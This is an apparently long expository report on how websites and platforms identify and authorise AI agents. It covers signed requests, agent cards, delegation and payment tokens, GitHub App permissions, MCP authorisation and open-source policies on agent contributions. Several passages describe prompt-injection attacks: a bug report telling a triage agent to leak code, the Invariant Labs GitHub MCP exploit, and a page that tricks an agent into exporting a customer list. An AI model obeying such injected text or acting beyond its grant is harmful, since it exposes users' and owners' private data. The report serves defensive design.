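A replay is a second use of a genuine signature. Suppose somebody finds a copy of the florist's request in a badly protected log and sends it again within the minute. The signature still passes, so the shop receives a second order from the same agent. Because the signature covers the method, the path and the form, the copy can only repeat her order, and she may receive two power supplies. With the minimum signature, which covers only the domain and the Signature-Agent entry, the thief could send the shop any request in the agent company's name until the signature expired.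 The shop can catch replays by recording every nonce it receives. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not do this, which is why Cloudflare recommends such short signature lifetimes.

A request signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. The shop could suspect the theft only from the agent's behaviour, such as a burst of orders to new delivery addresses. The draft provides no way to revoke a key. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day with the setting in the draft's sample directory. If the directory is unreachable, sites keep the copy they have, so that a single outage doesn't cancel the company's keys everywhere.

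A signature from a company the shop has never heard of can also be valid, but the shop then learns only that it will be able to recognise the same party next time. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and start signing, then abandon the domain once it has a bad reputation. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software. If the shop cannot fetch the directory, they advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid. If a request has no signature, the shop learns nothing from it about who sent it.

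According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland raised the further risk that anyone can host anyone else's public key. If a site stores keys without recording where it found them, an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, sign a request with it and name agentco.example as the source. The site would recognise the key and credit the request to the wrong company. The September draft requires sites to look up each key together with the address that published it, which prevents this attack on sites that comply.

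### Signature Agent Cards

A domain name tells the shop little about what an agent does. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that each company publish a Signature Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its agent. The card gives a name, a contact address and the location of the keys. It can also contain details such as these:

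```
"web_bot_auth": {
  "expected-user-agent": "Mozilla/5.0 AgentCo",
  "rfc9309-product-token": "AgentCo-User",
  "rfc9309-compliance": ["User-Agent", "Allow", "Disallow"],
  "trigger": "fetcher",
  "targeted-content": "Products that users ask about",
  "rate-expectation": "avg=2rps;max=20rps"
}
```

The "rfc9309-product-token" line gives the name the agent looks for in robots.txt, and the "rfc9309-compliance" line lists the robots.txt directives it obeys. With a signature and a card, an owner who disallows AgentCo-User can check whether AgentCo's signed requests respect her rule, without having to wonder whether an impostor was using the name.

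The card gives a shop less information about purchases. Its "trigger" field has only two values, "fetcher" for requests that a user started and "crawler" for autonomous scanning, so an agent that reads a page and an agent that buys something both count as fetchers. The company also writes its own card, so a shop can use the signature to verify who published it but not whether the agent limits itself to 20 requests a second. The June 2026 draft is unfinished and still lacks a fixed format for request rates.

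Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, which are lists of card addresses. A site can download a registry instead of discovering agents one by one, and the registry's operator can notify sites when it adds or removes an agent.

### Who signs and who verifies

Several large companies already sign requests from AI agents. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Google signs some of those from Google-Agent. Google calls its system experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key. Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers.

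Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, have also added support for them. Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport because its usefulness depends on how many sites accept it.

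Signing also does not replace an owner's own rules. An agent that signs every request but calls itself Chrome still breaks Amazon's shopper terms.

Requests from an agent in the user's own browser are harder to sign. If a developer put its private key in every copy of its browser, somebody would soon extract it. The developer could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then be more involved in each visit. The Ninth Circuit excused Perplexity largely because only the customer's machine communicated with Amazon, and a shop could cite the signatures as evidence of the developer's greater involvement. Developers therefore have both a technical and a legal reason to leave these agents' requests unsigned.

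### Four questions about one order

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that sites want to identify agents for different reasons, including liability, security and commerce, and that each calls for different information. For the florist's order, the shop might ask four questions:

| Question | Why the shop might ask | What Web Bot Auth tells it |
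|---|---|---|
| Which company sent this? | To admit or refuse that company's agents | The domain that published the key, but not who runs the domain |
| Which running copy of the agent? | To have one faulty copy stopped | Nothing, unless each copy has its own key |
| For which user? | To apply her discount or bar a fraudster | Nothing |
| With what authority? | To know whether she agreed to this purchase | Nothing |

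Meunier and Major deliberately leave authenticating people and defining delegation out of their draft, and they warn companies against tying a key to one person. A request can carry two signatures, for instance if the florist's agent uses a remote browser that belongs to another company. The browser company can add a signature that covers the agent's. The second signature records that the browser forwarded the agent's request, but it does not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

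*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second question by proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Aviation authorities similarly register each aircraft as well as certifying the model. Anyone dealing with the instance could use its ID to look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Suppose the florist's agent gets stuck and submits the importer's fault form four hundred times. With an ID, the importer could ask the agent company to stop that session without blocking the company's other users.

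An ID that an agent announces without proof is as easy to forge as a user-agent string. Web Bot Auth could supply that proof, because it lets a company add information to a request and sign it. Deciding what counts as one instance of an agent would still be hard. Flanagan describes an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, and asks what the service dealing with the subagent needs to know.

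The third question matters most when many customers share one agent. If a thief uses a popular shopping agent with stolen cards, a shop that can identify only the agent must either tolerate the thief or block all the agent's users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one of an agent's users and lets the shop block that user alone. Cloudflare has also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to bring such ideas to standards bodies, but has not named its members.

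### Proving what the user authorised

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) take up the fourth question in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design extends OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three signed tokens. The first identifies the florist and comes from a service that already knows her, such as her email provider. The second describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and lists what she has authorised. For her order, it might allow this agent to buy one power supply for up to $40 before Friday.

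The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and compares the order with the limits, so an order for $60 would fail. The weak point comes earlier, when software turns the florist's request into those limits. She asked the agent to get her printer working again and mentioned neither a price nor a part. If a language model writes the limits for her, it may get them wrong, and signing them won't correct the mistake. She therefore has to review the limits before they take effect.

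Without such a token, agents often act with the user's credentials, so records show the user as the one who acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of a malicious web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list. The company's logs would show an employee running a legitimate export. A token that names both the employee and the agent would at least show that software had acted.

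As Flanagan notes, a service can check that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it. A shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, but a library that lends an e-book may only need to know that one of its members approved the loan.

Payment companies have gone furthest in building this kind of evidence. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. In a press release from Cloudflare (2025), a Visa executive said merchants should not have to choose "between blocking bots and serving real customers". The florist's purchase would work like this:

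1. Her agent signs its request to the shop, with a tag that states whether it is browsing or paying. The shop checks the signature against the keys of agents that Visa has approved.
2. The agent adds a signed object that describes the customer, for example with a disguised form of her email address. The shop can use it to find her account.
3. The agent adds a second signed object with the payment details, in encrypted form or as a hash that the shop can compare with the card it receives.
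4. The shop checks that the same nonce appears in all three parts, so nobody can attach her payment details to a different request.

Together, these signatures show that an agent approved by Visa vouches for this customer and this card. But the florist herself has signed nothing, so if the agent misunderstood her and ordered a second printer, the shop would still receive valid signatures.

The version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025 adds the customer's signature. The shop signs the final basket and price, and the florist reviews them and signs with a key on her phone or computer. If she won't be present, as with the agent that reorders her labels, she signs conditions in advance, such as allowing labels from this shop, up to $30 an order, until the end of June. The agent presents those conditions with each order, and the card network receives another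 signed record showing that an agent took part. If she later disputes a purchase, her bank can compare it with what she signed.

A signed basket is also evidence of the shop owner's consent. A server accepting an agent's order is weak evidence that its owner wants such orders, but a shop that has set up its software to sign baskets for agents has chosen to sell to them. The other delegation proofs show only that the florist agreed, so a shop that bans agents can accept those proofs as genuine and still refuse the order.

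### Why an honest agent might stay hidden

An agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse. Suppose sites detect and block 40 per cent of visits by agents that pose as people. An agent that never signs its requests then gets through 60 per cent of the time, so a developer loses business by signing unless sites admit more than 60 per cent of signed visits. A rule that targets signed agents would penalise only those that identify themselves honestly. This may help explain why the 2025 AI Agent Index found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for most of the agents it covered.

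One reason for agents to identify themselves is that hidden agents already face obstacles. In slides about reCAPTCHA, Google's system for detecting bots, the presenter told an IETF working group that agents are "guilty by association" because abuse-prevention systems treat automation as a sign of abuse. The presenter argued that users, agents and sites all want legitimate tasks to succeed, but these systems get in the way. A signature could let a site skip the puzzle for an agent it trusts or give that agent a higher rate limit.

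That answer works for a shop that blocks agents because it fears fraud, but not for a site that blocks them because they skip its advertising. Such a site will use the signature to block them more accurately. This benefits the owner, since a refusal she cannot apply is of little use to her. The florist also gains a little if the agent learns of the refusal early and buys elsewhere. Her agent's developer gains nothing, and will probably sign only where sites treat agents that hide worse than agents that identify themselves, or where the law requires disclosure. Meunier and Major do not create that pressure, because they write in their draft that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for treating a request differently.

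### Who decides which agents count as verified

The protocol lets any site check an agent's signature without earlier contact between the two. But most owners have no time to judge hundreds of unfamiliar domains, so they rely on somebody else's list. Cloudflare keeps the best-known one. Its *The age of agents* sets three conditions for a "signed agent": end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community, a site about AI agents, accepts that this vetting is useful quality control for paying customers but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web.

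Cloudflare's list of verified bots now takes account of conduct as well as identity. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced regular checks on whether the bots honour robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they have sent too many requests. This helps owners, because a signature identifies a bot but does not show whether it follows their rules. But Google and OpenAI maintain that fetches for a waiting user need not follow robots.txt. The standard does not settle this question, and Cloudflare's network is so large that a decision by the company to require compliance could matter more than the standard. Cloudflare also sells tools that let owners charge bots for access, so it is not a neutral judge.

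Competing lists would reduce this power. Guerreiro and colleagues allow anyone to run a registry, and owners could choose one whose policy suits them. Competition has been slower to appear among the networks that enforce the lists. Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed another Cloudflare protocol for recognising trustworthy visitors. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, drew attention to the phrase "on Cloudflare's network" in the announcement.

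### What identification reveals about users

An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than her own browsing does. Flanagan compares visiting several airline sites with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that suits the traveller's medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If sites could link the agent's requests to each other and to her, they could work out her aims as well as her actions.

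Web Bot Auth alone reveals little about someone who uses a large company's agent, because thousands of other users share the same key. A person who runs her own agent and publishes keys on her own domain is easier to track, since every site can recognise her. Hashed user IDs and delegation tokens also allow tracking if the same code or name appears at every site. A different code for each site would let a shop bar a fraudster without helping it track her elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's identity service gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to their agents, with an option to remain pseudonymous.

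Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a scheme that hides the identity of the agent's operator too. The operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy, which might require it to be a registered company. If it does, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement. At a new site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site then issues a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The proof includes a code specific to the site and the time period, so the agent can't use the same endorsement to get a second credential from that site before the period ends.

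The site learns nothing about the agent's identity except which anchor approved it. It can cap each agent's requests or admit only agents from anchors it trusts, but it can't ban particular companies or review what a particular agent did last month. An owner therefore can't use this system to refuse Perplexity but admit OpenAI. This is partly intentional, because Rescorla and Barnes want to stop sites from discriminating against individual bots. The IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting gave their proposal forty minutes, the same as Web Bot Auth.

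Browser makers and Cloudflare are working on similar tokens for both people and agents. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, the design prevents sites from using a token to track someone or reconstruct their browsing history. Anonymous tokens still carry a risk, because the requirements for getting one can grow. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes the warning that "what gets proven can expand" and gives the example of a site that demands a Google account first.

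### Small developers

A student who builds an agent for twenty friends can sign its requests cheaply with a domain, a key pair and free software, and no longer has to buy dedicated internet addresses to make the agent recognisable. Getting the agent accepted is harder. Agent Community reports that developers who want Cloudflare's approval must apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic to pass a threshold, and that Cloudflare delists inactive agents. The student's agent may never send enough requests to qualify, and sites that block unapproved agents will stop it from growing.

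The student could run the agent on a large platform that signs its customers' requests. She would share a reputation with the platform's other customers, so a site that blocked the platform after one customer's abuse would also block her. Keys for individual customers, which Amazon plans for AgentCore, would separate her reputation from theirs but make her an unknown signer again.

Anchors might suit her better, because a site's owner would judge the anchor's policy rather than the size of her agent. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that an anchor could, for example, require a payment of $100. The price has to exclude abusers without excluding students, and they concede that one bot can obtain many credentials if registration is cheap and the standards are low.

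## Granting access by app installation and scoped tokens

A signature can identify the company behind an agent, but the owner still has to decide what the agent may do. On some platforms she can do this by installing an app, which means approving a named application, with listed permissions, on resources she chooses. This is the fullest form of consent an owner can give. The platform blocks whatever she has not granted, whereas visitors can ignore a permission file.

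The main example is GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each project there keeps its code in a repository, along with a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests that people post. A company or a group of maintainers can hold several repositories in a shared account called an organisation.

### Installing a GitHub App

Suppose the maintainers of the florist's printer driver receive more bug reports than they can sort. A software company offers them a triage agent, which labels each report, asks for missing details and closes duplicates. The company first registers the agent as a GitHub App. A new app has no permissions by default, so the company selects which to request, such as reading and writing issues. Anyone can register an app that requests any type of permission, so registration does not mean GitHub has vetted the agent.

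The company then sends the maintainers to an installation page. According to GitHub, this page lists the permissions the app requests, and the person installing it chooses whether it can access all the organisation's repositories or only some. They must accept or decline the permissions as a whole. An organisation's owners can install any app. A repository administrator can install an app on that repository if it doesn't request permission to manage the organisation or administer the repository. Other members can only request an installation, and GitHub sends their request to an owner.

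Under these rules, a contractor with administrator rights over one repository could install an agent there without asking the organisation's owners. In December 2025, GitHub added a setting that allows only owners to install apps, but owners have to turn it on (GitHub, 2025).

To do its work, the agent needs an access token. The app sends GitHub a signed request, and GitHub returns a token that expires after an hour. The app can ask for a token that covers less than the installation, but never more. For the driver's bug reports, the request might contain this:

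```
{
  "repositories": ["label-printer-driver"],
  "permissions": { "metadata": "read", "issues": "write" }
}
```

If the agent tries to edit the driver's code with this token, GitHub returns an error that names the permission it lacks.

The maintainers can also see what the agent has done. When an app acts on behalf of a user rather than as itself, GitHub labels the action as the app's work for that user. GitHub adds the label itself, so the app's developer can't leave it out. Amazon wanted similar disclosure from Comet but depended on Perplexity to provide it.

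If the company later wants its agent to edit code as well, it can add that permission to the app's list. GitHub then asks the account's owner to approve the addition. If she refuses or doesn't respond, the app keeps its old permissions. Amazon, by contrast, treated continued shopping as acceptance of its new terms.

An owner can uninstall an app, or suspend it to block its access while keeping it installed. GitHub warns that neither step cancels the permission individual users have given the app to act for them. The app may still act for those users in other accounts where it is installed until they revoke that permission.

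### The platform, the account holder and the resource owner

An agent on GitHub may need permission from up to three parties. The platform decides which programs may use its systems, and the account holder decides who may act in her name. The resource owners, here the driver's maintainers, decide who may work on the repository. One person can fill two of these roles, as when a programmer sends an agent to work on her own project.

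OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to her account without sharing her password, and that access can include resources that belong to somebody else. The developer first registers the application with the platform. The application sends the user to a page on the platform that lists the scopes the application is requesting, and if she approves them, the platform issues a token. GitHub Apps use this process when they act for a user. GitHub also has an older type of application, the OAuth app, which doesn't need to be installed.

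By default, a new GitHub organisation requires an owner to approve each OAuth app, according to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*. If an owner turns these restrictions off, any member who approves an app for her own use also gives it access to the organisation's private resources. Some apps that GitHub classes as privileged can access those resources even with the restrictions on. Owners can approve an OAuth app only for the whole organisation, not for a single repository.

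A personal access token takes the place of a password. A user creates one and can give it to any program without telling GitHub which. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which have specific permissions on chosen repositories, and classic tokens, which have broad scopes and work on every repository their user can access. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, an owner must by default approve each fine-grained token that members create for the organisation's resources. Classic tokens need no approval, but an owner can block them.

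| How the agent gets in | Platform's consent | Account holder's consent | Resource owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub App | Yes, through registration | Needed only if the app acts for a user | Yes, through installation on chosen repositories |
| OAuth app | Yes, through registration | Yes, through approval of its scopes | Only if the organisation restricts OAuth apps |
| Fine-grained personal token | To the token, whatever program uses it | Yes, by creating the token and handing it over | To the token, by default |
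| Classic personal token | To the token, whatever program uses it | Yes, by creating the token and handing it over | None, unless failing to block such tokens counts |
| Agent in a logged-in browser | To the user's own visits | Yes, by letting the agent use the browser | To the user's own actions |

An owner who approves a fine-grained token knows which member will hold it but not what software will use it. The member might request a token for a backup script and paste it into an AI agent the next day. The owner has even less information about an agent working in a logged-in browser.

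### The least a triage agent needs

The driver's maintainers can limit the triage agent's permissions to writing issues in one repository and reading that repository's metadata, such as its name and description. It needs no permission to read the code, because the repository is public and GitHub lets every app read public repositories.

Suppose instead that the lead maintainer is in a hurry and gives the agent one of her own classic tokens. She cannot limit it to issues, because GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, which also covers classic tokens, lists no scope for issues alone. The narrowest scope that would work, `public_repo`, also lets the agent change code in public repositories. She picks `repo`, which covers private repositories too.

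| | App installed on the driver's repository | Lead maintainer's classic token with `repo` |
|---|---|---|
| Label and close bug reports | Yes | Yes |
| Change the driver's code | No | Yes |
| Read her private repositories | No | Yes |
| Invite collaborators | No | Yes |
| Work on her employer's code | No | Yes, unless the employer blocks classic tokens |
| Name on the agent's comments | The app's | Hers |
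| Expiry | One hour for each token | None, unless she sets a date |

Even if the maintainer trusts the agent's developer, the agent reads every bug report, and anyone on the internet can write one. A report could contain a prompt injection telling the agent to copy her employer's code into a public comment. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack, in which an issue planted in a public repository led an agent to publish details of the user's private repositories in a pull request. The same attack would fail against the installed app, even if the model followed the injected instructions, because the app's token does not give it access to those private repositories.

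Even the narrow grant allows more than the task requires. GitHub has no permission for labels alone, so an agent allowed to label reports can close all of them too. The permission also does not limit how many comments the agent posts or ensure that the reports it closes are duplicates.

The maintainers could also restrict the account instead of the token. GitHub has introduced a "Moderate" role, which lets its holder edit issues without access to the code. Maintainers could run the agent from a machine account with only this role. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do no more than the user who created it, so even a broad token from that account would not let the agent change the driver's code.

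### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

GitHub's permissions work only on GitHub, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to many different services. An owner runs an MCP server, a program that offers agents tools for tasks such as searching a catalogue or creating an issue. The agent's software, the client, calls these tools. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. An owner who builds an MCP server presumably wants agents to use it, and she can leave out any tool she does not want them to have.

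MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth. Suppose an agent wants to read a user's files on a protected server. Under the current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it would go through these steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses, and its reply normally states the scope required, such as `files:read`. The client also learns where to find the authorisation server, which issues the tokens.
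2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server. The preferred way is to give a web address where its developer has published a description of it.
3. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser, and the user approves the request.
4. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client has to state which MCP server it wants the token for.
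5. The client repeats its request with the token. The MCP server checks that the authorisation server issued the token for it and then returns the file.

If the agent later needs to change a file, the MCP server refuses again and specifies the extra scope required, which the client can then request from the user. This lets the first grant stay small, but only if the server's owner has configured the first refusal to specify a scope. Otherwise, the client requests every scope that the server advertises.

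Without the check in step 5, a malicious server could take the tokens that agents send it and use them at another service. For the same reason, an MCP server must not pass a client's token on to anyone else.

The user's approval in step 3 is the account holder's consent, but the platform may not have made any decision about this agent. Under an older method, a client could register itself by sending the authorisation server a message, and nobody at the platform had to review it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project deprecated that method in July in favour of published descriptions, which at least link a client to a web domain. But an authorisation server may accept any client with a valid description. Under the specification, each platform also decides whether to ask for consent from a separate resource owner, such as the organisation whose files the user can open.

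Under the MCP specification, authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate directly with the client on the user's own computer should not use the specification's authorisation process. Those servers take their credentials from the computer's settings, where a user may well have saved a classic personal token.

The July version also makes it easier for a server to pause during an action and ask the user a question. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said this would let its tools ask a user to confirm before running a query that deletes data. A shop with an MCP server could ask the user to confirm each order in the same way. But the answer would reach the shop through the agent's software, so the shop would have to trust that the software had asked a person.

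### Approval by habit and approval by administrators

A consent screen does little good if people approve it without reading it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing a phone app. Users of agents may see more of these screens, because connecting one agent to ten services can mean approving access ten times. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), Carleton calls repeated consent prompts one of the biggest pain points for companies that use MCP.

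Organisation owners who approve access can be overloaded too. GitHub emails them every day about fine-grained tokens awaiting approval, according to GitHub's *Managing requests for personal access tokens in your organization*. It also suggests that owners of large organisations may want to stop members from requesting apps, to reduce the number of requests. A member who can't request the right app may then give the agent a classic token, which nobody has to review.

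MCP's maintainers have tried to solve the problem by moving the decision to the employer. Their workplace extension, which they declared stable in June 2026, replaces separate prompts with a single sign-in (InfoQ, 2026). It relies on the identity provider, the service employees already use to log in to their work software. An administrator approves a connection once, and employees then get access through their existing groups and roles, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*.

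When an employee's agent needs a service, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider that the company allows the connection. It then exchanges the statement for an access token at the service's own authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this removes the consent screen in the browser. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, points out that the service's server still issues the tokens, so the service keeps some control.

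This arrangement suits a company's own data. If the company keeps its project plans in Atlassian's software, it is the resource owner, and its administrator can consent for it. But the employee can no longer decide whether an agent should act in her name. One administrator is more likely to read the list of permissions than hundreds of busy employees, but the administrator's mistakes affect everyone. The same is true of GitHub's July 2025 change, which lets large customers install apps automatically across all their organisations (GitHub, 2025).

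An administrator's approval also applies only within the company. If an employee's agent orders supplies from an outside shop, her employer can approve the purchase but cannot consent on the shop's behalf.

### Borrowed authority

An agent with its own permissions can use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the driver's maintainers install a second agent that can edit code and takes requests from comments. A volunteer with read-only access asks it for a change. If the agent uses the installation's token, GitHub checks only the app's permissions and allows the change. If it uses a token that the volunteer has authorised, GitHub also checks her permissions and refuses. The installation alone therefore does not protect the maintainers, and the agent's developer has to choose the right token for each request.

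Security researchers call a program that outsiders can exploit in this way a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a version that bypasses the consent screen through a proxy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under one registered identity. Suppose the florist has used such a proxy to reach her online calendar. When she approved it, the calendar service stored a cookie in her browser so that she would not see the consent screen again. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and sends her a link. When she opens it, the calendar service recognises the proxy, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The attacker's client receives a code that it can exchange for access to her calendar.

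The proxy can prevent this by asking the florist about each new client before contacting the calendar service. Every client reaches the calendar service under the proxy's name, so the service cannot easily prevent this itself. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that an MCP deployment may span several systems and organisations. The owner of the last system in such a chain may have consented only to the program that contacts her directly.

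### Permission that outlasts its purpose

An installation token expires after one hour, which reduces the harm if somebody steals it. The owner's consent lasts until she suspends or uninstalls the app, because the app can keep obtaining new tokens until then. The app also stays installed when the person who installed it leaves the organisation. GitHub presents this as an advantage, since the project's tools keep working. But if the maintainers stop using the triage agent and forget to remove it, its developer can still edit their issues years later.

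Older OAuth tokens have no time limit. GitHub (2026) made short-lived tokens the default for new OAuth apps in August, although developers can opt out. If the developer of an existing app switches to expiring tokens, the app's existing tokens remain long-lived, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. If an organisation's owner turns off the restrictions on OAuth apps and later turns them on again, every app that the organisation had previously approved automatically regains access.

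Fine-grained tokens expire within 366 days under the default policy for organisations, but classic tokens need no expiry date. GitHub deletes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this doesn't remove the token of a forgotten agent that still uses it every night.

Standing permissions are attractive to thieves. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Google's security researchers said the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Because the companies had already approved Drift, the attackers could use its tokens without breaking into Salesforce or tricking anyone into approving access.

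### Where nobody can install an agent

App installation works only where a platform supports it and someone is available to approve the request. The printer manufacturer, the online shop and the importer have no installation page. To offer one, an owner needs an API, a list of permissions, software to enforce them and a way to withdraw them. Some countries require banks to build interfaces for outside applications, but the importer has little reason to build one for a fault form.

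A request to install an agent may also wait indefinitely because the driver's maintainers have abandoned the project. GitHub treats the lack of a reply as a refusal, which protects the project but also keeps out an agent the maintainers might have welcomed.

The florist's own agent can propose a change to the maintainers' public project without an app installation, because GitHub normally lets any account holder do so. If she gives the agent a personal access token, it has to be a classic one, since fine-grained tokens don't yet work for contributing to public projects that the user doesn't belong to. The maintainers have no approval page where they can refuse her agent, and they may first learn of it when its pull request arrives.

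## Open-source maintainers and contributions from agents

The driver's maintainers had no page on which to refuse the florist's agent, and in a sense they had already invited it, because a public open-source project asks strangers to report faults and propose fixes. The project's licence also lets anyone copy and change the code, so the agent could correct the label setting on the florist's own computer without asking anybody. Proposing the fix to the project, however, takes the maintainers' time, because somebody has to read the proposal, test it, ask questions and, if the project accepts it, maintain the new code for years.

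The effort of writing a fix used to limit how many strangers sent one. Agents remove most of that effort but little of the work of reviewing the fix. The law also gives reviewers little help. GitHub lets users open pull requests from their accounts, and in *Intel v. Hamidi* the California Supreme Court did not count the time staff spent reading unwanted messages as an injury.

### What the invitation covers

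An open-source project's invitation to contribute has limits, because it would be pointless if one sender could use up all the reviewers' time. Similarly, the storekeeper in Grimmelmann's Alabama case left matches out for his customers, but not for one customer to take the whole box. An agent that opens fifty pull requests in a night probably exceeds the invitation, even if the project has no rule about agents. One tested fix from the florist's agent is a harder case, because her name is on it and she can answer questions, but she may not understand the code.

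Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue". Some refuse AI-generated work on such tasks because even a correct solution from an agent can defeat the task's purpose. The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a popular Python library that draws charts, explains that "good first issue" tasks exist to bring in newcomers who may stay, so the project closes AI-generated pull requests for them. The *Policy on generative AI* for silx, a scientific library, forbids AI on easy issues because their value "is for a human to learn by doing".

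### The rules projects have adopted

The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, declared AI-assisted contributions "expressly forbidden" in April 2024, citing copyright, ethics and quality. The next month NetBSD, another operating system, adopted guidelines under which code from a language model is "presumed to be tainted code" and needs written approval from the project's core team. QEMU, software that emulates computer hardware, decided in 2025 to decline contributions believed to contain AI-generated content. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for a model's output.

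Those three rules depend on where the code came from, so they cover a programmer who pastes in ten lines from a chatbot as well as an agent working alone. Other projects' rules depend more on who deals with the maintainers. Matplotlib lets contributors use AI to understand its code or find ideas, but its list of unacceptable uses begins with "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project". The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a numerical computing library, forbids agents to submit pull requests autonomously: "A human must check any generated code and submit a pull request".

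Several projects require a person to take responsibility for each contribution. The *Generative AI / LLM Policy* of attrs, a Python library, requires every contribution to be backed by "a human who unequivocally owns the copyright". After the matplotlib dispute described below, a small project called Amsterdam went further in *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*, limiting contributions to "identifiable human participants" who accept full responsibility for them.

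Some projects let contributors use AI if they disclose it. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line but bars agents from automating contributions. The *AI Usage Policy* of Ghostty, a terminal emulator, states that "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed." Contributors must name the tool and be able to explain their changes without its help.

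The florist's position would vary a good deal if the driver's maintainers copied one of these policies:

| Policy copied | Could her agent open the pull request alone? | Could she submit its code herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | No | No |
| Matplotlib | No | Only if she could have solved the problem without AI |
| NumPy | No | Yes, after checking the code and taking responsibility for it |
| Ghostty | No | Only if she disclosed the AI and could explain the code unaided |

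A florist who can't program would fail most of these tests, but she could still help by describing the fault. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted on Willison's weblog, complains of reports in which a model's confident guesses about the cause obscure a real problem. He wants the command the person ran, what she expected, what happened, and the exact error. The florist can supply all of that, and her agent can help her find the error message.

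All these policies rely heavily on contributors' honesty, because good AI-written code looks like any other good code. The attrs project concedes that it cannot realistically police how people write their code. Disclosing AI use also makes a contributor easier to refuse, just as signing requests makes an agent easier to refuse.

Projects can at least make their rules easy for agents to find. JabRef, a reference manager, has an AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions that coding agents look for in a repository. Its *AI Usage Policy* explains that some sections are repetitive on purpose because that helps language models comply. Like robots.txt, such a file can't stop an agent that ignores it.

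### Security reports to curl

curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, has the best-documented experience of machine-written submissions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures throughout. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he reported about two security reports a week. About 20 per cent were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, and only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

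Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, tried several ways to keep out AI-generated vulnerability reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, he added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The rewards had given people a reason to send in guesses.

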